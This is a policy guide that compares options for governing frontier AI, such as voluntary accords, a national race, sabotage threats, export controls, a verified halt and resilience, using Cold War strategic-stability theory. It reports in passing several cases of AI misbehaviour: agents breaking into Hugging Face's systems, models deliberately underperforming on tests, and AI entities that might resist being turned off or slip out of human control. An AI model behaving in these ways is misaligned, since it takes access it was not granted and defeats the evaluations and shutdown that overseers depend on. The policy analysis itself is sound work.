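# How to judge options for governing frontier AI by their effects on strategic stability and risk

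## What is being decided, and the ideas needed to judge it

Frontier AI governance is the set of rules, agreements and threats that determine who may build and use the most capable AI systems, within what limits, and how others check that those limits hold. A government chooses among these arrangements while at least one rival does the same, and each reacts to what it thinks the other is doing. A rival can see a faster building programme as preparation for attack, even when the government behind it considers it prudent, and can see restraint as an opportunity to exploit. There are six broad options: today's mix of laws and voluntary commitments, a national race for the lead, threats of sabotage, controls on the spread of chips and models, an international agreement with verified limits, and a strategy of building enough resilience to withstand the transition to advanced AI. The ideas for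 comparing them come mostly from Cold War nuclear strategy and fit AI imperfectly.

### The technology and its two leading states

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, also include specialised models and the agents and robots that run on them. They set no threshold of size or computing power, because what counts as frontier changes with the technology and with the tools and permissions a system has. This makes rules hard to draft, since a threshold that covers only the leading systems this year may cover ordinary ones later, or miss a smaller model with better tools.

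The boundary has already moved far. METR, a research group that compares AI agents with human experts, measures the length of task, in hours of expert work, that an agent completes half the time. The strongest systems have reached the range above 16 hours, where METR calls its estimates highly uncertain. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh add that agents are still so unreliable in complex real-world work that test scores can't establish what they can do there.

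Two further terms describe where the technology may be going. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad spectrum of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all tasks. Definitions of both terms vary, but much of the strategic worry rests on the expectation that the first state to develop such AI will hold an overwhelming and lasting advantage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) identifies that expectation as the driver of an all-out race.

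Frontier AI is also dual use, meaning it can serve both civil and military, or both helpful and harmful, purposes. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a model that does the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. Such a workforce could repair a country's software, but it could also find every security flaw in a rival's, and Mitre warned of a "splendid first cyber strike". Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gives reason to doubt that a model would become a weapon so quickly. It argues that militaries gain from a technology mainly by working it into training, doctrine and routine, which they do slowly. A lead in models would then become a military lead only after a delay, if at all.

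Perry World House treats China as a global leader in AI alongside the United States, so neither government can plan on being the only leader. The centre's earlier report, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), predicts that the race between them will intensify as AGI gets closer.

### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival powers have little reason to race in arms or to strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling did most to shape the idea, around 1960. He saw that two states might both prefer peace and still go to war. Suppose each side's missiles could destroy the other's if launched first. In a bad enough crisis, each government wonders whether the other is about to launch and knows the other is wondering the same, so waiting begins to look dangerous. Jervis explains in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*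 that even a peaceful state could then rationally attack, because it expects the other side to attack if it doesn't. Its efforts to protect itself make matters worse, since the adversary sees them and prepares in turn.

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin concluded that enemies share interests even in military policy. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, the book's aims for arms control were to avoid a war that neither side wants, reduce the costs and risks of the competition, and limit the violence if war comes.

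The term is now used much more broadly. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) reports three usages identified by Edward Warner, an American arms-control negotiator. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first and to build up a nuclear force. A broader one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear states, and the broadest is harmonious relations in general. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) ties the narrow usage to a joint Soviet-American statement on arms negotiations, but governments also use the term in other ways. Acton found that Russian officials extended it to conventional forces, while Chinese writers doubted that it applies at all between unequal powers. Two governments can therefore endorse "strategic stability" in the same communiqué while agreeing on very little. The narrow sense is the useful one for comparing policies.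 Strategists have long used it for this purpose, and Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) describes it as a criterion for judging particular weapons and strategies.

The two halves of strategic stability concern different moments. Arms-race stability concerns the incentive to build more or faster because a rival might. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 that shows this incentive in a decision about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain or only Russia built a line there, that country would gain an advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would be no worse off than before except for the money spent. The memorandum recommended that Britain build, but it did not list the possibility that neither country would.

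Crisis stability concerns the incentive to attack or escalate once a confrontation has begun. In August 1978 two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, within easy reach of bomber bases. The United States raised the alert at five bases and dispersed the aircraft. Dispersal makes bombers harder to destroy on the ground, but raising an alert also readies forces for use, and Acton points out that the other side may read it as a step towards war.

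Acton regards the two halves of strategic stability as one problem on different timescales. A state that fears its forces are vulnerable can use them within minutes, raise their alert level within hours, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. Khrushchev's decision to move missiles to Cuba in 1962 was partly a response to news that Washington had studied a first strike the summer before. Acton also counts vulnerability to non-nuclear attacks that could destroy a state's nuclear forces or its ability to operate them, which would clearly include AI-assisted cyberattacks.

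### When striking first looks cheaper than waiting

Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, a study for the American research institution RAND, turned the fear of surprise into a comparison of costs: the cost of striking first against the potential cost of waiting and risking an enemy first strike. A much simplified version shows how the comparison works. Let F be the loss a state expects if it strikes first, S the loss if it waits and the rival strikes, W the loss it expects from a peace that lasts, and p the chance that the rival will strike. Attack looks cheaper when

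F < pS + (1 − p)W

In a made-up example, S is 100, F is 80, and W is zero because the state is content with peace. The state gains by attacking only if it thinks the chance of an enemy strike is above 80%. If the enemy's forces become easier to destroy and F falls to 20, the state gains by attacking when it thinks that chance is above 20%, even though neither side's intentions have changed.

Kent and colleagues found that cutting the number of weapons did little for stability by itself and could even reduce it, because the types of forces and the way each side based them mattered more than the totals. An agreement to cap computing power for AI might likewise do little for stability, or reduce it, if it left each side's remaining capacity in a few exposed places.

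Much Cold War analysis concentrated on the gap between F and S and neglected W. Jervis objected that a state's view of its future under peace strongly influences what it does. If F returns to 80 and W rises to 85, because the state expects a rival's growing lead to leave it at that rival's mercy, the state gains by attacking even if it is certain that the rival would never strike. Such an attack is preventive, meaning that the state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Pre-emption responds to an attack that seems imminent, whereas preventive attack requires only a pessimistic forecast, and many forecasts of AGI are pessimistic in this way. Burdette and Demelash put the probability of preventive war over AGI low in absolute terms. They find that a state is relatively more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one, so the leading state deserves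 as much attention as the one behind.

### The security dilemma

The security dilemma underlies both kinds of instability. Many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Jervis illustrates this with the British navy. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid coasts, cut trade and isolate colonies. Germany therefore had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

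The severity of the dilemma depends heavily on how much a state would lose by trusting a rival that then cheats. A state that could absorb the loss can wait for clearer evidence, but one that expects ruin must act at the first ambiguous sign. Jervis cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the country could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe "all but certain" if the Soviets got there first. The argument about AGI is similar. If a lead of some months brings permanent dominance, restraint is reckless unless the rival's restraint is certain. If a follower can catch up or protect itself, a state has time to check what its rival is doing.

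The rivals' preferences also matter. Jervis contrasts the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, every hunter prefers to cooperate and catch the stag, and leaves to chase a rabbit only if he doubts the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, at least if they play only once. Reassurance can solve the stag hunt, but the prisoner's dilemma needs repeated dealings or some way to make cheating less attractive. People who disagree about AI treaties often disagree, without saying so, about which of these games Washington and Beijing are playing.

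### How far the nuclear ideas carry

Some historians and strategists think the theory of strategic stability is overrated. Yost (2011) argues that proponents of the stability models overestimated how useful the models were, given what was later learned about Soviet decisions. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, finds little historical support for the belief that arms races, accidents or surprise drive states into wars nobody chose. He argues that the superpowers reached an understanding over Germany and Berlin in 1963, when the United States held a large nuclear advantage, and that their détente broke down after the 1972 arms treaties had supposedly secured stability. Jervis, who did much to develop the theory, conceded in 1991 that it is hard to find even one war that both sides would have called off immediately after it started.

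Acton replies that advocates never claimed vulnerable weapons were the main cause of war, only that such weapons add dangerous pressure once relations have broken down for other reasons. The reply is sound, and it means we should expect less from a good stability rating. An option with a good rating adds little pressure of its own, but it does not settle the underlying dispute, whether over Taiwan or something else.

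New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Perry World House doubts that a model of arms control built for two superpowers can serve three nuclear peers. Private companies also build most frontier AI, and the technology changes quickly. Perry World House considers these two obstacles to an agreement real but often overstated. One reason is that commercial testing standards are already partly public, which makes them easier to write into an agreement than secret military programmes.

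### Five criteria that pull against each other

Stability is only part of what a government wants from an option. Five criteria cover the main aims:

- On stability between major powers, an option does well if it leaves rivals little reason to build more or faster out of fear of each other.
- On behaviour in a crisis, it does well if nobody gains by attacking or escalating once a confrontation has begun.
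- On capacity to act and defend, what counts is how far a state can still develop and use AI, protect its systems and people, and respond to attack.
- On nonproliferation, an option succeeds to the extent that it keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading to more states, groups or individuals.
- On risk control, it succeeds to the extent that those who do hold frontier AI become less likely to cause a disaster through accident, carelessness or loss of control.

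No option can be best on all five, and an old proposal to share technology shows why. In the 1980s President Reagan planned a shield against nuclear missiles and offered to transfer some of the technology to the Soviet Union once it existed, as Freedman recalls in *Strategic Arms Control*. The offer addressed a real Soviet fear that a shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived an American first strike. With its own shield, the Soviet Union would have had less reason to fear falling behind, but it could also have struck first and used the shield against whatever missiles the Americans had left. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that a nationwide defence on either side generally erodes first-strike stability, though a thin one, enough to stop an accidental launch or an attack by a small third country,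 might do no harm.

Sharing an advanced AI model would raise the same difficulty more severely. A rival that receives a system for finding software flaws can fix its own networks and feel safer, but it can then use the system to attack the sender's networks. Sharing the system might ease the race, but it would weaken the sender's defences and give another party a dangerous capability. Sharing a method for keeping AI systems under human control looks safer, as long as the method does not also make the rival's weapons more reliable.

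Similar trade-offs shaped Cold War policy. Gavin describes how the United States kept West Germany from seeking nuclear weapons by promising to defend it with American ones. To make the promise believable, the United States kept plans for early and even pre-emptive nuclear use, which stability theory warned against. It accepted a less stable relationship with Moscow to prevent proliferation.

Because the criteria conflict, the order of the work matters. An analyst first describes each option in enough detail to show who must do what, then turns the five aims into tests that the evidence could show an option fails. Before applying the tests, the analyst asks whether outsiders can observe the activity an option limits, since a promise that nobody can check will do little to reassure a rival. The analyst then judges each option against each aim separately, using the evidence for that aim. The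 analyst combines the five judgements last, because an overall verdict reached earlier tends to bias the judgements meant to support it.

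## Describe the options in terms that allow comparison

An analyst can compare two options only when both descriptions answer the same questions. Seven entries are enough for the purpose:

- whom the option binds (states, companies, researchers or nobody)
- what it limits (training, research, release, exports or conduct)
- at what threshold the limit starts to apply
- how others check compliance
- how they enforce the limit when someone breaks it
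- how long the arrangement lasts
- how it ends, including how a party may leave

It is easy to neglect how long an agreement lasts and how a member can leave it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970 for an initial term of 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. It lets a member withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

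### Why "an IAEA for AI" is not yet an option

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported a similar body for AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft moratorium, noted that few people had tried to write a concrete proposal despite the interest.

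Two later proposals show how much the phrase can cover. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an International AI Agency that would monitor national regulation and promote access to AI and its benefits. Training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) or more would receive extra scrutiny, and developers might eventually need a regulator's approval to start them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also want international inspectors and borrow from the nuclear treaties, but they would ban every new run above 10²⁴ FLOP.

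GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. A run of that size would attract no special scrutiny under Belfield's threshold but would be illegal under the ban, at 20 times the limit. To enforce the rules, Belfield would deny advanced chips to countries whose regulation the agency had not certified, while Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the offending project. Without these details, someone asked to rate "an IAEA for AI" on risk control, or on what it leaves a state able to do, could defend almost any answer.

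### The published sets of options

Several authors have sorted the possibilities already, but they were not all sorting the same kind of thing.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four scenarios for how the world might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. In Off Switch and Halt, countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development and eventually use them. In the US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and control everyone else's AI. In Light-Touch, governments leave development to companies. In Threat of Sabotage, rival states hold back each other's AI development by threatening to interfere with it.

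Barnett and Scher rate the risk of loss of control, misuse, war and the lock-in of a bad regime in each scenario. Off Switch and Halt is medium on lock-in and low on the rest. The National Project is high on all but misuse. Light-Touch is high on loss of control and misuse and medium on the other two. Threat of Sabotage is high on war, low on misuse and medium on the other two. These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements and follow mainly from how they describe each scenario. They appear to have rated the halt as a working regime, because they list the difficulty of setting one up separately, among its drawbacks. None of the four ratings measures what a state can still do and defend, which is a large part of what a defence ministry would want to know.

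Belfield's four options are all institutions: domestic regulation based on computing power, the international agency, a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT, and a joint project run by the United States, its allies and companies. They are meant to support each other, with access to chips as the reward for joining. They do not include a race, sabotage or a halt. Belfield assumes that the best AI will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power, and accepts that the case for all four would be much weaker if that changed.

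A simpler division, common in writing on AI safety, has three strategies: cooperative development under regulation, a bid by one country or alliance for strategic advantage, and a global moratorium. The choice among them depends on how hard it is to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend (the alignment problem) and on how soon very capable systems arrive. Long timelines and easy alignment favour cooperation. Short timelines make a bid for advantage more attractive if alignment is manageable, and a moratorium more attractive if it is not. This division is helpful because readers can see which facts should change their minds. But it treats all three strategies as feasible, so it can't be used to decide whether a moratorium is worth attempting, and it leaves out the case where states threaten each other instead of cooperating or racing.

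In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (RAND, 2025), Mazarr and Agachi offer six archetypal strategies for the United States. Their subject is wider than frontier AI. They expect the use of AI in business, government, education and the military to change how nations rank, perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts claim, and they think plans that deal only with the technology miss much of the challenge. Because each strategy is for one country, it cannot fill the entries on who else is bound or how anyone would check a rival, which limits its use in comparing governance options.

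The four sets contain scenarios, institutions, advocacy strategies and national strategies. A government can adopt an option but cannot choose a scenario, because a scenario includes what other governments do. Filling in the seven entries requires the writer to state which parts of an option are within the government's power.

Riding out is not a separate option in MIRI's set, Belfield's set or the three-way division. Frelinger and Mueller, who published it in April 2026, present it as neither a plan to win the race nor a plan to restrict its pace. MIRI's nearest equivalent is defensive acceleration, which means investing heavily in protective technology. Barnett and Scher discuss it as a remedy within Light-Touch but doubt it would work against biological weapons.

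### The six options side by side

| | Present rules | National project | Threatened sabotage | Controls on spread | Verified limits (as a halt) | Riding out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Six companies by promise; other developers where EU or state law applies | Domestic laboratories; no rival agrees to anything | Nobody by agreement; any state bidding for dominance is a target | Chip makers, exporters, cloud firms, model developers | Member states, and through them all their developers | Nobody abroad |
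| What it limits | Unsafe conduct in training and release | Rivals' access to chips, models and secrets | A bid for dominance | Transfer of chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities | Size of training runs; research towards superintelligence | Nothing; the state strengthens itself |
| Threshold | None in the accord; training compute in some laws | None for the project itself | Whatever a rival finds intolerable | Chip performance or model capability | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; monitoring above 10²² | None |
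| How others check | Internal teams, outside auditors, regulators | They rely on espionage | Espionage, perhaps with agreed monitoring | Licences, customs, chip tracking | Chip registers, inspections, interviews, whistleblowers | No check needed |
| Enforcement | Reputation for the accord; penalties under the laws | State power at home; technological superiority abroad | Cyberattack, then possibly physical attack | Refused licences, fines, sanctions | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | None; resilience discourages attack |
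| How long it lasts | No fixed term | Until the lead becomes lasting dominance | While rivals can see and reach each other's projects | While suppliers cooperate and substitutes are poor | Until development is safe, potentially decades | Through the transition to AGI |
| How it ends | A company stops complying, or new law replaces it | Dominance, defeat or a turn to agreement | Agreement, undetected breakthrough or war | The exporter lifts it, or targets build their own supply | Cautious resumption, or collapse | The transition is over |

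The threshold row matters most for threatened sabotage, because each state has to guess what triggers an attack if no one has written it down. The best-known form of this option is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Three of the six options (present rules, the national project and verified limits) need a fuller description before anyone can judge them fairly.

### Present rules

American policy rests largely on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six companies signed it: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an order issued the same day, 29 September, told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so despite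 its title the accord covers today's frontier models.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the four layers of safeguards in the one-page document. Companies keep internal controls during training and deployment that cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and stop models from accessing systems without authorization. An internal team verifies that the controls work. Third-party auditors assess them independently, and an independent board committee reads the audits and makes sure the faults are fixed. None of the layers includes a capability level at which a company must stop.

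Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that an accord shaped with the industry is better than years of rulemaking by agencies far slower than the technology, and that it introduces safety standards without letting China catch up. The argument about speed has some merit, because a company can change an internal control in a week, while a statute that sets a numerical threshold can be out of date before it takes effect. Barnett and Scher consider the light-touch approach extremely unsafe, but still credit it with bringing quick economic benefits and provoking other countries less. Supporters can also argue that companies remain subject to ordinary law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that firms may use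 safety worries to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

Binding rules also exist, mainly outside Washington. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. It allows the European Commission to demand information, evaluate a model, require changes or a withdrawal, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws deal mostly with disclosure and risk management and don't cap what a company may build, although the EU can act against a particular model.

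The accord's weakness is enforcement. It has no formal mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". It does not appear to apply to any company beyond the six American ones that agreed to it, which leaves out the rest of the American industry and all Chinese companies. In June the president had ordered a scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, but that is also voluntary. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, an Indian news agency's summary of a report by India Narrative, concludes that until the government can assess advanced systems itself, it depends on assurances from the companies that make them. An outside auditor reduces this problem only if it is free to report bad news to someone who can act on it.

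Little of this changed in the autumn. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported the day after the signing that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. In early November the accord still created no enforceable federal requirements. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report due within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. The force first met at the end of October to consider how existing liability law might apply to AI companies. Applying that law to them could eventually make present rules stricter without a new statute.

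### The calls to pace development

The accord followed pressure from inside the industry. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories then signed an open letter urging the industry to "pace the frontier", according to Townhall. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It sets out three steps, according to the news agency ANI: outside evaluators embedded in the laboratories, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the essay within days.

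The strongest argument for pacing is about competition. A company that slows down alone loses its place to one that doesn't, so even executives who fear the technology keep going. If all slow down together, none loses much. The accord took up the evaluation part of this programme, but its four layers contain nothing about speed. One reason may be that competitors who agree to hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. The industry had asked for an exemption, and Townhall says the accord should end that "dubious" request. That seems wrong with regard to pace, because an accord about audits doesn't permit companies to coordinate a slowdown.

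Townhall proposes a second accord that would redirect the companies rather than slow them. Each developer would spend at least 75% of its computing power on serving users and at most 25% on internal self-improvement. By one estimate it cites, less than 40% now goes to running models for any purpose. This proposal at least has a number in the threshold entry, but the number limits only a share. If a company's total computing power grew fourfold, the 25% allowed for self-improvement would equal all the computing power it had before. The checking entry is also uncertain, because Townhall relies on evaluators supposedly already embedded in the laboratories under the first accord, while Baker Botts lists only third-party auditors, who need not be stationed there.

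### The national project

A national project concentrates a country's money, chips and researchers under state direction to reach advanced AI first. Barnett and Scher base their version on the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and of Amodei, which is surprising given Amodei's later essay. Their version aims to deny powerful AI to adversaries, chiefly China but also terrorists and other hostile states, and to advance American AI, probably as far as superintelligence.

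Under this plan, the government first helps domestic companies with security and restricts exports, then becomes heavily involved in development. The project uses AI to automate AI research, so that each generation of systems speeds up work on the next. If the resulting superintelligence does what its developers intend, the state turns its lead into a decisive technological, military or economic advantage. It can then shut down competing projects and perhaps bring other countries into an international regime it leads.

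Supporters of the project start from the premise that the rival will not stop. If that is right, restraint only determines who develops advanced AI first. A government well ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety, which companies in a close race cannot do without falling behind. It can also protect its models from theft. Belfield cites a RAND scale with five levels of security for AI developers and reported in 2024 that no company met the third, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The top levels, meant to stop hostile states, may require help from intelligence agencies. Security is the best argument for the project, because a laboratory that cannot prevent the theft of its models helps its rival catch up. Even Barnett and Scher expect a central project to apply safeguards more easily and to limit proliferation.

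They object that too much has to go right. They list seven challenges: keeping the lead, keeping advanced AI from terrorists, avoiding war, overcoming any limits of hardware or software, avoiding misaligned systems, converting the lead into decisive advantage, and preventing an authoritarian seizure of power at home. Suppose, for illustration, that the project had an 80% chance of meeting each one and that the chances were independent. The chance of meeting all seven would be 0.8⁷, or about 21%. The chances are not independent, since a longer lead would help with several challenges at once. A supporter could also fairly reply that every option looks poor when someone lists all its conditions.

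The length of the lead matters more than the arithmetic. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If so, a national project could also spend roughly six months on safety, unless export controls or faster research widened the gap. The gap is also hard to measure. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter restatement of the four scenarios, points out that tests of AI models are unreliable and that a model may deliberately underperform on them. MIRI also argues that the winner would lose power to superintelligent systems with goals of their own. That follows only if nobody has solved alignment by then, and supporters hope the lead would give them time to solve it.

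The United States has not adopted this option. The Super Intelligence Force aims to keep America in the lead, and developers have pledged computing power worth $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science. But companies still decide what to train and when, and still compete with one another. A Chinese national project would have the same seven entries with the names exchanged, so anyone who thinks an American project would be stabilising should check whether they think the same of a Chinese one.

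### Verified limits: a halt

MIRI separates the ability to stop AI development from the decision to stop it. Its Off Switch would provide the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous projects anywhere. Building it would not commit anyone to a halt, and governments could agree to it while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. Barnett and Scher think it would also help against terrorism and other security threats. In the template, an Off Switch fills the entries on checking and enforcement but leaves the threshold for later. The drawback is that the parties would have to agree on the threshold during an emergency, unless they settled it in advance after all.

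Scher and colleagues supply the remaining details in a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition meant to include nearly every country, and would be the first members of its Executive Council. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the H100 is a leading Nvidia AI chip), which cost about $500,000 in 2025. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would allow for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

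The treaty would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but they propose it because better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, progress would close the hundredfold gap between the treaty's two thresholds in a little over four years. A training run too small to need approval could then match what today takes a run at the edge of the ban. A sudden advance could shorten that time, and one estimate credits the transformer, the design behind current language models, with a sevenfold saving by itself. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, which Scher and colleagues think would make the restrictions easier to check through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers. They admit that it is hard to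 predict how well the treaty's checks and enforcement would work.

The case for a halt begins with the risk that AI causes human extinction, which many experts put at around 10%. No regulator would license a power station at that level of risk. The halt has to be international because a country that slowed down alone would achieve little. Even an agreement between the United States and China would probably last only a couple of years before a third country caught up, unless the two enforced it on everyone. The halt also has to be long, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Its proponents concede that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want the option of continuing for decades. They would lift restrictions once researchers had years of success on alignment problems and agreed on methods that work, and once there were strong controls on misuse and proliferation and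 a globally monitored project to continue development.

They acknowledge that the treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, expose sensitive information to inspectors, and create surveillance powers that a government could abuse. On surveillance, they argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people at one company would be a greater threat to freedom, which will persuade only someone who already expects superintelligence soon. The chips would also still exist, so a country that openly broke the treaty could resume quickly. Destroying the chips and their factories might stretch that delay to a decade or more, but they judge it too costly.

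The draft also assumes that no existing model is dangerous to run, so it limits only training. Scher and colleagues say that if a dangerous model already existed, governments would have to control its use as well, with more intrusive measures. The attack on Hugging Face was not a catastrophe, but it came from models already trained, so a limit on training alone looks less sufficient than it did in 2025.

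### Verified limits: a joint project

The other form of verified limits would pool frontier development. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would train frontier models in a few heavily protected facilities. He calculates that by 2030 a leading training run could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4, and require tens of millions of chips, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Only the richest companies and states could pay for that. He argues that if there will be so few projects anyway, a shared one would be more legitimate, safer and less open to misuse than one that belongs to a technology company or a single state. The partnership would begin with a pilot, grow if the pilot succeeded, then absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

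That order is a problem because China would face a project that combined most of the world's advanced chips and researchers without it, with an agreement promised for later. Belfield calls the partnership less adversarial than the alternatives, which it would be for the allies. But until China joins or can inspect the project, the partnership has the same first entry as a national project, with more countries included. The globally monitored project that Scher and colleagues imagine after a halt avoids this problem, but it requires the halt first.

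Belfield also counted on national regulation, which has since weakened in the United States. When he wrote, executive order 14110 required developers to report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Diplomacy, however, has advanced. American and Chinese officials resumed talks on AI in May 2026 after a break of about two years, and in September their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Scher and colleagues propose starting with confidence-building steps like these and adding limits in stages. The September agreement does not yet set any limits, thresholds, or procedures for checking and enforcement.

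## Turn the five aims into questions that evidence can answer

Supporters of almost any option can claim that it promotes stability, whether by settling the contest, as with a national project, or by suspending it, as with a halt. A useful test question is one whose answer could count against the option. For behaviour in a crisis, one such question is whether the option raises or lowers what a state gains by striking first. The answer depends on facts that people who disagree about the option can still agree to examine, such as how many data centres an attacker would have to disable and how soon their owner could replace them.

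### What the published rubrics ask

Mitre told the Senate subcommittee that AGI presents five hard national security problems, and offered them as a rubric for judging the next US National Defense Strategy:

- wonder weapons, meaning a sudden and decisive capability such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to reply in kind
- systemic shifts in power, for example if AI changes whether it is easier to hide forces or to find them
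- nonexperts who learn to make weapons of mass destruction from an AI that acts as a "malicious mentor"
- artificial entities that act independently and may resist being turned off
- instability, as states race for AGI and misjudge each other's progress and intentions

In a talk that June, Mitre stressed that progress on one problem may undermine progress on another. For example, a government that speeds up its own programme is less likely to face a rival's wonder weapon, but it gives the rival more reason to race. This is a good reason to judge an option on all five problems together.

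The problems correspond roughly to the five criteria, but they have no indicators and no threshold that a strategy must meet to pass. They are also one country's problems, so the rubric doesn't cover whether a rival would accept the strategy.

Barnett and Scher ask four things about each of their scenarios: what preconditions would make it viable, what its main difficulties are, how to reduce them (if necessary by switching to another strategy), and what a successful end would look like. The question about preconditions is the most useful because it leads to facts someone can check. Threatened sabotage, for example, works only if states can see each other's projects clearly and can disable one before it gives its owner a decisive advantage. But Barnett and Scher don't specify how much visibility would be enough.

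In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared five American proposals: OpenAI's 2023 account of its own safety approach, a plan from three civil-society groups, a paper by 24 scholars, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and a framework from four senators. They asked why each proposal would govern AI, what it would govern, who would do it and how, and then identified what had to be true for it to succeed. Four of the five depended on a government with enough technical talent, and four depended on an industry of outside auditors able to examine frontier systems. The research CSET cites, however, finds that auditors often lack independence and that audit standards are poorly scoped. The White House accord also depends on such auditors.

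CSET left out the question of when to govern because the proposals rarely specified the order of their measures. It also acknowledged that its cases lacked many international perspectives, and it deliberately did not judge the proposals' merits. Its method can show when a proposal depends on an institution that does not exist, but a proposal with every institution in place could still make war more likely.

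A fourth rubric has the same limitation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses the IAEA's nuclear safeguards on six qualities of good governance. It rates them strong on accountability but strained on corrigibility, the ability to correct failures, because correction depends on the political will of states. These qualities describe the institution and don't show whether its rules make rivals safer.

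### Test questions for the five criteria

The questions below combine the aims in Mitre's rubric with the kind of checkable conditions that Barnett and Scher and CSET look for.

| Criterion | Test question | What to observe | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability between major powers | Does one side's building push the other to build more? | Budgets, chip orders and data-centre plans after a rival's announcement | Plans hold steady | Each announcement brings another |
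| | Could a cheat gain a useful lead before anyone noticed? | Time to detect a breach, against time to exploit it | Detection comes first | The lead comes first |
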